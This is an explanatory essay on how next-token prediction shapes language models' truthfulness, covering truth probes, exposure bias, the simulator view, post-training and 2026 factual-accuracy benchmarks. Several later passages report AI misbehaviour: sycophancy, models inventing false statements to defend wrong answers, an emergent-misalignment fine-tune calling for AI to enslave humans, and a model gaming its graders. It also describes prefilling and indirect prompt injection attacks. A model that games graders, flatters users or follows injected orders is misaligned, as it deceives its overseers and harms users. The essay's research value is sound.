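The networks did favour the correct solution over one coherent false rule, which added the same constant to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% in the largest network and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. False rules may also do worse when the text contains other evidence against them. When problems included cross-checks, the networks preferred the correct solution in 61% to 71% of pairs, but nobody has measured this effect using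 the share, which is more reliable.

### False answers that a network can predict

Errors can vary from problem to problem and still be predictable. In a further experiment with larger networks, each false answer was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and digits in the problem determined which. The table gives the correct answer's share for a network with 474 million parameters on new problems, always against the same set of possible errors:

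| What determined the error | Share of the correct answer, % |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9 |
| Sum of three digits | 48.8 |
| Sum of two digits | 49.2 |
| One digit | 43.4 |

Rules based on more digits are harder for the network to learn. The difference between random errors and errors determined by one digit persisted in networks with up to 3 billion parameters. When compared with only the error that the digit indicated, the correct answer had a share of 65%, so its low overall share does not mean that the network preferred the false answer. The network spread the rest of the false probability over the other errors. It may also have been less sure of its arithmetic, which Krestnikov could not rule out from the saved results. Architecture may matter too, because a GPT-2-style network of similar size gave the correct answer a share of only 51.2% when the errors were random.

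Unpredictable errors do less harm when a model uses greedy decoding. Suppose the false 70% of texts about knuckle cracking named ten different diseases, each in 7% of the texts. Greedy decoding would then pick the true answer, which appears in 30%. In the original experiments, the largest networks solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, but 35.5% after training on coherent ones. Popular misconceptions are more like the coherent errors, because people tend to repeat the same false claim.

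### Why prediction can still reward tracking the truth

In the mathematics experiments, nothing at the start of a text indicated whether its solution would be correct, but real texts often contain clues. Suppose that, of 1,000 texts about knuckle cracking, 250 are medical reference works, and 240 of these give the true answer. The other 750 are casual posts, and only 60 of these give it, so 30% of all the texts are correct. A model that recognises the kind of text can give the true answer a probability of 0.96 in reference works and 0.08 in casual posts. This reduces its expected loss from 0.88 bits to 0.36. To do this, it has to learn the true answer, the false one, and which kind of text usually gives each.

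Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper that models represent the writers of their training texts as personas, some more truthful than others. A model can then generalize a writer's truthfulness from one subject to another. In support of this, they found that a probe could use a model's activations to predict, before the model began its answer, whether the answer would be truthful. They also found that fine-tuning a model on true answers about some subjects made it more truthful about others.

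Style is one clue to a writer's reliability, but it can mislead. Jiahuan Li and colleagues found in 2024 that, when training texts contradicted each other, models favoured the claims in formal texts with few spelling mistakes. The same preference would lead a model to favour a false claim over a true one if the false claim appeared in the more carefully edited text.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked whether a model could learn to track truth without clues from style. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat.

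To study the consequences, they generated texts with two statements each, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both statements are true. Otherwise, a program fills in both answers at random from a list of A possibilities. Call the hidden variable that distinguishes the two cases the truth bit. A model that has memorised the facts can work out the truth bit from the first statement and use it to predict the answer in the second. For a long list, its loss on that answer is approximately:

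| | True text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the truth bit | log₂(1/ρ) | log₂ A + log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) |
| Model uses the truth bit | 0 | log₂ A |

Averaging the difference over true and false texts gives the binary entropy of ρ:

H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

If half of the texts are true, using the truth bit saves 1 bit per text. If 99% are true, it saves an average of only 0.08 bits per text. Most of that saving comes from the 1% of texts that are false, on each of which the model saves 6.6 bits.

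Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether falsehoods cluster in real text, using articles in which each event was labeled for whether it happened. They kept only the events labeled certainly true or certainly false, and about 2.1% of these were certainly false. If false events were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.04% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

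This is weak evidence for the hypothesis because of how the labels were made. In *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to judge only from the text. An article that correctly reports that a planned strike did not happen would therefore seem to contain a "false" event, and a confident lie would count as true. The articles come from Wikipedia, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news. The clustering may show only that some articles mention more events that did not happen.

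### How the truth signal forms

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on their artificial texts, which covered 512 subjects and 512 possible answers, and 99% of which were true. The network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It then gave the right answer in the second statement a probability of nearly 1, even when the first statement was false. A linear probe could not separate true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network learned to lower its probability for the right answer after a false first statement.

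The delay makes sense because memorised facts help with 99% of the texts, whereas the truth bit helps mainly with the other 1%. When false texts were even rarer, the signal took longer to appear, but it still appeared when one text in a thousand was false. It did not appear when there were no false texts and the whole network was trainable.

In a simplified version of this network, the signal comes from comparing the answer in the text with the stored one. If they match, their contributions to the activation vector cancel out; otherwise, both remain and make the vector longer. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, then rescales the vector to a fixed length.

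Suppose the vector has a component of 3 that points to the right answer for the next statement. After a true statement, the vector has no other component, so rescaling it to length 1 gives a component of 1. After a false statement, the vector also has a component of 4 at right angles to the first. Its length is then 5, so rescaling shrinks the first component to 0.6. The right answer therefore gets a lower score, and the network spreads its probability more widely.

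Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences with the same true and false pairing also memorised facts first and separated true from false later. For a model trained on web text, the researchers examined checkpoints of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. They put either true or false statements before a fact and measured how often the model completed the fact correctly, how well a probe could tell which kind of statements came before, and how much higher the entropy of the prediction was after false ones:

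| Training step | Facts completed correctly, % | Probe score (chance is 0.5) | Extra entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 72.7 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Here the two phases overlap, perhaps because the model kept encountering new facts during training. The entropy gap grew further after recall had nearly levelled off. There was no evidence that layer normalisation created the signal in Pythia, so large models probably use a different mechanism.

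In the artificial texts, the true answer for each subject is also by far the most common one. The network therefore compares each statement with the answer that was most common in its training texts, which may be false. If most texts say that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the same mechanism would treat that falsehood as the stored answer and the correction as a mismatch.

### Truth probes and their critics

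Researchers found signals that seemed to track truth before anyone had explained why training would produce them. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched for such a signal without labelling any statements as true or false. They gave models each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". They looked for a direction in the activations that assigned the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, with one of them close to 1. On average, a probe based on this direction was slightly more accurate than the models' own answers.

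Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that many yes-or-no properties besides truth meet these conditions. When they added a fictional character's opinion to the prompts, the method often found that opinion instead of the right answer.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied models using statements labelled true or false about simple subjects such as cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. In sufficiently large models, probes trained on one subject often worked on others. The researchers also changed a model's activations along the direction they had found to separate true statements from false ones. This made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which suggests that it uses this information.

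Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that two early probing methods could fail on negated statements. For example, a probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" might fail on "Paris is not in Japan". Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on both affirmative and negated statements produced a direction that worked for both.

Tests published in 2025 suggest that probes generalise much less well beyond simple statements. Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect models' own errors and found that the probes often failed on other datasets. Waïss Azizian and colleagues found that the directions for different tasks had little in common, so a probe trained on one task worked poorly on another. Patrick Haller and colleagues changed how statements were presented while keeping their meaning. They found that the activations separated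 true from false less clearly as the statements became less like the training text.

These failures are what we would expect if the signal comes from comparing text with stored facts. A model has to recall a fact before it can make the comparison, and models often fail to recall a fact when the wording changes. Another possible explanation is that the probes learned features of particular datasets.

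A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than truth. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 85 coherent statements, contradictions, paradoxes and puzzles. A probe distinguished the coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where chance is 0.5, although the model labelled only 55% of the items correctly. But a coherent statement can be false, such as "Lightning never strikes the same place twice". Even the result for coherence is tentative, because Lee wrote all the coherent statements as controls, and the probe may have detected some other feature they shared.

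### Why a truth signal need not control the output

Training rewards a truth signal only if it improves prediction, and in a text full of falsehoods the best prediction may be another falsehood. In the artificial texts with 512 possible answers, a model that ignores the truth bit gives the right answer in the second statement a probability of about 0.99, even after a false first statement. An ideal predictor tracks the truth bit, so in the same case it gives the right answer a probability of only 1/512, or about 0.002, although it has memorised that answer.

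Ravfogel and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In simple statements about which languages people speak, the right answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear probe could separate true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. When they shifted the activations in one layer towards the average for true statements, the right answer tended to become more probable, even after false statements. The test covered only one kind of fact, but it suggests that the model used the signal the probe detected, and that false context made this signal lower the probability of the right answer.

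Kenneth Li and colleagues had used a similar method in 2023 on Alpaca, an early assistant based on Meta's LLaMA. Shifting its activations raised its score on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. The model therefore contained information that could have made its answers more truthful, but it did not normally make full use of it.

A model can also fail to give a correct answer even when its activations contain enough information to identify it. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes of models' activations revealed more factual knowledge than the models' answers did. In some cases, a probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, yet the model did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

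Post-training can strengthen the link between the signal and the output by rewarding true answers even when they follow false statements. How well this works depends on how well the people or programs giving the rewards can tell true answers from false ones. If they rate a popular misconception as true, post-training will reward the falsehood that the model learned from the text.

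## Why the likeliest continuation is not always safe

Suppose a leaflet gives the dose of a medicine as 5 mg, and a model gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.9. If that probability fell to 0.6, the loss on the digit would rise by log₂(0.9/0.6), or 0.58 bits. Averaged over a leaflet of 1,000 tokens, the increase is 0.0006 bits per token, and the model could offset it by raising the probability of each of 37 ordinary words from 0.90 to 0.91. But a nurse who sampled the dose from the model with a probability of 0.6 would get a wrong one 40% of the time instead of 10%.

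The loss would rise by the same 0.58 bits if the choice were between "big" and "large", because cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that the author wrote, not on the harm a wrong token could do. When a model lacks the capacity to learn both, training therefore favours a common turn of phrase over a rare but fatal drug interaction.

Even a perfect prediction can be a bad reply. Suppose that 95% of the texts about a drug's dose address adults. If a question doesn't mention the patient's age, the likeliest continuation is the adult dose, and a model that gives it a probability of 0.95 matches the texts exactly. Someone advising a parent also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do. If there is a 5% chance that the patient is a child, and a wrong dose is 100 times as harmful as asking for the patient's age, answering has an expected harm of 0.05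 × 100 = 5, while asking has a harm of 1. Asking is the better reply, but it is an unlikely continuation because drug leaflets rarely contain questions for the reader.

Developers could give more weight to the loss on doses. If the extra weight depends only on the context, the best possible prediction at each position stays the same, because log loss is strictly proper. The weighting would help by making a small network devote more of its capacity to doses, but it still would not teach the network to respond with a question about age.

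### Flawed code and hostile exchanges

A model may have learned a safe continuation and still produce an unsafe one, because the context makes the unsafe one more likely. Suppose a fifth of programmers are careless and leave a security flaw in half of their functions, while the rest leave one in 5% of theirs. The first function in a file then has a 14% chance of a flaw. If it has one, Bayes's rule raises the probability that the author is careless from 20% to 71%, and the chance of a flaw in the next function rises to 37%. After two flawed functions in a row, it is 48%. The same inference lets a model recognise a list of translations, but here it makes further flaws more likely when a person who wants help with a flawed program needs secure code.

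In 2021, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, a GPT model with further next-token training on code. Codex wrote worse code than it could otherwise write when the prompt contained subtle bugs. The gap remained even when the prompt included instructions to write correct code, and it was wider for larger models. In 2020, Samuel Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the openings of sentences from the web and generated 25 continuations of each. An automatic classifier labelled at least one continuation as toxic for 88% of the toxic openings and 48% of the others. Neither model was trained on human preferences, so next-token prediction is a reasonable explanation for both results.

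Assistants resist bad contexts much better than base models do, but people can still try to exploit the tendency to continue a bad context by writing the start of the assistant's reply, which is called prefilling. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests), Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but resists prefilling slightly less well.

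### Training on human text and running on model text

With teacher forcing, the context in training is always real text, but in use the model continues its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that critics have confused two problems here, one that arises when the model runs and one when it learns.

A common criticism of next-token prediction is that errors compound. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This calculation assumes that only one answer is right and that the model never recovers from an error, which is true of few conversations. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that it also assumes the model has learned to predict each token well. If it has, a program that checks the output and backtracks after a mistake might still recover a good answer.

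They therefore designed a task in which teacher forcing prevents the model from learning good predictions in the first place. The task can be pictured as a map on which five roads lead out of a town, each through four villages. The model reads a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring places, along with the name of the last village on one road, and has to write the route from the town to that village. Working backwards from the last village is easy, because only one link leads into each village.

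With teacher forcing, however, the model is given the correct first village when it predicts the second, and so on. It can find each later village by looking up the next link, without using the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first village requires planning, and a model that guesses it gets 80% of the villages right under teacher forcing, but only 20% of the routes right when it generates them on its own.

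Learning to predict the first village could in principle teach the model to plan, but it provides very little guidance. Finding the village takes a chain of look-ups, and if any of them is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess. With four look-ups and ten candidate procedures for each, the model has to find one combination among 10,000 without credit for getting part of it right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

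The experiments supported this account. The researchers trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and a different architecture called Mamba on up to 200,000 maps. The models fitted the training routes perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than picking a road at random. When the researchers supplied a random first village, the models nearly always followed that road to its end. Training on routes written backwards greatly improved the results. Hiding the earlier part of the route during training also greatly improved them, but only on some of the easier maps. On most of the other maps, models trained this way could not fit the training data.

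This task is very artificial, and Bachmann and Nagarajan only conjecture that the same problem leads to contrived plots in stories. But a low average loss can clearly hide failure at the one token where planning matters. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how, in use, the model can get the early token wrong and the error then spreads through the rest of the output. The usual name for this mismatch between training and use is exposure bias.

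When a language model answers a yes-or-no question and then explains its answer, it produces the "yes" or "no" before the reasons for it. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number was prime. The models often began with the wrong answer and then made false statements to support it. When the researchers showed GPT-4 those statements separately, it recognised 87% of them as mistakes.

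### A model's own words as evidence

Even a model that predicts human text perfectly can also draw wrong conclusions from its own output. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert has been told which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert's choices correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

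Now the model has to choose without being told. It picks each box with probability ½. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the chance is still one half. Write a for the choice, o for what is in the box and θ for the location of the prize. The two predictions are

p(o | a) = Σ p(o | θ, a) p(θ | a)

p(o | do(a)) = Σ p(o | θ, a) p(θ)

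The notation do(a) marks a choice the model made itself. The formulas differ only in the last factor. The expert's choice is evidence about θ because the expert knew θ, but the model's own choice is not.

A second example of this problem involves five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model treats its own plays as the expert's. Each time it plays machine 3, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75, or ⅓. A losing play therefore doubles the odds, making the model more confident that machine 3 is the best. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. It never tried machine 1, which was the best. In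 the three simulations where the model did not treat its own choices of machine as evidence, it ended up playing mostly machine 1.

People who write "the trial found no side effects" have usually read about a trial. A model can generate that sentence without any such information and then continue as if it had read about one, adding a journal and a date. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the rest of the context settles the matter, for example when the prompt contains a report of the trial. Their remedy is to let the model make its own choices during training while an expert gives the right choice for each. A fixed collection of the expert's past choices, which is what a text corpus provides, would not achieve the same.

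In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as each word came up. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They counted a new step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

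The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth step. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, so the length of the conversation was hardly a problem for them, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Asking the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem of earlier errors, whereas removing the earlier turns from the context reduced it.

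Sinha and colleagues attribute the effect to training on likely continuations. That is plausible, but the models had also gone through post-training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of next-token prediction. Long contexts also cause errors in other ways. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites studies in which irrelevant sentences, or even blank space, lowered accuracy. In its own tests, inserted blocks of text disrupted a counter that the model had to carry from step to step far more than they disrupted the work within each step.

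### The base model as a simulator

If the context determines which author a model imitates, it may be misleading to ask whether a base model is honest or dangerous in general. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote the context, and that these inferences affect what it generates. (The hypothesis that models represent truthful and untruthful personas is a special case.)

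Since 2022, some AI alignment researchers have called base models, which are trained only to predict text, simulators. They compare these models to a program that computes the laws of physics. It can simulate a falling rock or a fight between two people, and its rules don't favor either fighter. Similarly, a base model can produce characters with any aims that the text makes plausible.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with a game in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking questions. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, whereas a person would have had one object in mind from the start.

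If this view is right, good behaviour with one prompt should be weak evidence of good behaviour with another that suggests a different author. Post-training should make a helpful assistant by far the most likely character without removing the others, and some unusual contexts should bring them back. Further training that suggests a different kind of author might also change the character as a whole.

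A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues fits the last prediction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did not do this when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The simulator view explains this difference well, since the same code no longer suggested a malicious author, but the experiment did not rule out other explanations.

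Critics object that the view is little more than a new name for next-token prediction. Its defenders reply that it at least prevents worse mistakes, such as assuming that a base model is trying to answer the question. I think a more serious problem is that the simulated characters lack information that real authors have. A simulated pharmacist can write like a real one without having seen the patient's records, and, as Ortega and colleagues show, may then treat invented details as known. Real networks are also imperfect simulators, as the inconsistent maps of Manhattan suggest. Once reinforcement learning has trained a network to earn rewards, its output need not resemble what any author would have written, so the view applies more to base models than to today's agents.

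### What post-training changes

In a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI called the language-modelling objective "misaligned", because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They therefore trained GPT-3 on demonstrations and then on human preferences between its answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the given text, the share of answers with made-up information fell from 41% to 21%.

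Part of the gain comes from selecting the format of a helpful reply, but training with rewards can also do two things that the original loss cannot. It can penalise a wrong dose 100 times as heavily as a clumsy adjective. It also scores text that the model itself generated, so the model trains on the kind of context it will have in use. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning for this second reason in 2015.

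Developers can specifically reward factual accuracy. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues used a program to check the claims in a model's answers, or to measure how sure the model was of them, and trained the model to prefer the more accurate answers. Its rate of factual errors was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions than that of Meta's Llama 2 chat model of the same size.

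Retrieval makes the right answer more likely, but the retrieved page may contain a stranger's instructions, such as an order to forward the user's emails. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection. A base model has no built-in way to distinguish the user's words from the page's, so post-training has to teach the distinction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate in resisting these attacks rises from 96.23% to 99.79%.

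Reasoning before answering helps with the problem of early commitments. A model could solve the map puzzle by first writing out the route backwards, and it could check an answer before saying "yes". OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason at length before they reply and to recognise their own mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned in this way were equally accurate at the hundredth step whether the earlier totals were right or all wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue the context. But they also found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning, which may fully explain the result.

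Reasoning does not reliably improve recall of facts. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. o3 also answered more of the questions correctly, because it made more claims overall.

### Factual accuracy and abstention in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, scores factual recall with a benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only about 5.

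In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the October edition, the best score is 54. The table compares two models from that edition with GPT-5.5, which is from an earlier one. All the figures except the net scores are percentages, and several of them follow by arithmetic from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Share of questions it failed to get right that it answered wrongly | Net score |
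|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier edition) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 recalls the most facts of any model in the October edition. Gemini 4 Carbon recalls fewer but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers, because it declines to answer far more often. Fable would win under a scoring rule that rewards guessing. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is rough, but the higher scores are unlikely to come from easier questions, because the new edition removed those that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.5, had already scored 44 in another edition before October.

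A low rate of wrong answers does not show that a model answers many questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in that edition, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question it could not answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October edition, 4%, but its net score is not among the three highest, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

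These results are more convincing than developers' own because they come from an independent tester. Anthropic says that hallucination and sycophancy are "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. But Artificial Analysis subtracts one point for every wrong answer, whether it concerns a drug or a minor composer, so the net score, like the training loss, does not measure how much harm the errors would do.

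### The costs of post-training, and which stage to blame

Post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI reported that on a multiple-choice test, the average gap between GPT-4's probabilities and its accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after reinforcement learning. This makes the probabilities less useful for deciding when to trust an answer. Because OpenAI tested the same model before and after, the change comes from post-training and not from next-token prediction.

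Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to trace to one stage of training. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, so training on their preferences can reward agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that limited sycophancy. But Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models repeated users' views about as often before reinforcement learning as after it. Text that starts with a strong opinion often continues in agreement, so next-token prediction may produce some sycophancy by itself.

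Other failures have little to do with likely text. The GPT-6 Astra card describes cases in which the model reasons about how its work will be graded, and sometimes acts on this in a way that undermines the test. Training for rewards gives a model a reason to learn about graders, which next-token training does not do because it involves no grader. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The agents in those incidents had gone through extensive post-training, so the incidents are not evidence about what next-token prediction does alone.

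Pretraining may also have played a part. To separate its effect from that of later training, researchers would have to run the same test on the base model and on versions from each later stage, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's calibration. Improvements are also hard to attribute. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI attributes the better alignment to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining text to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.
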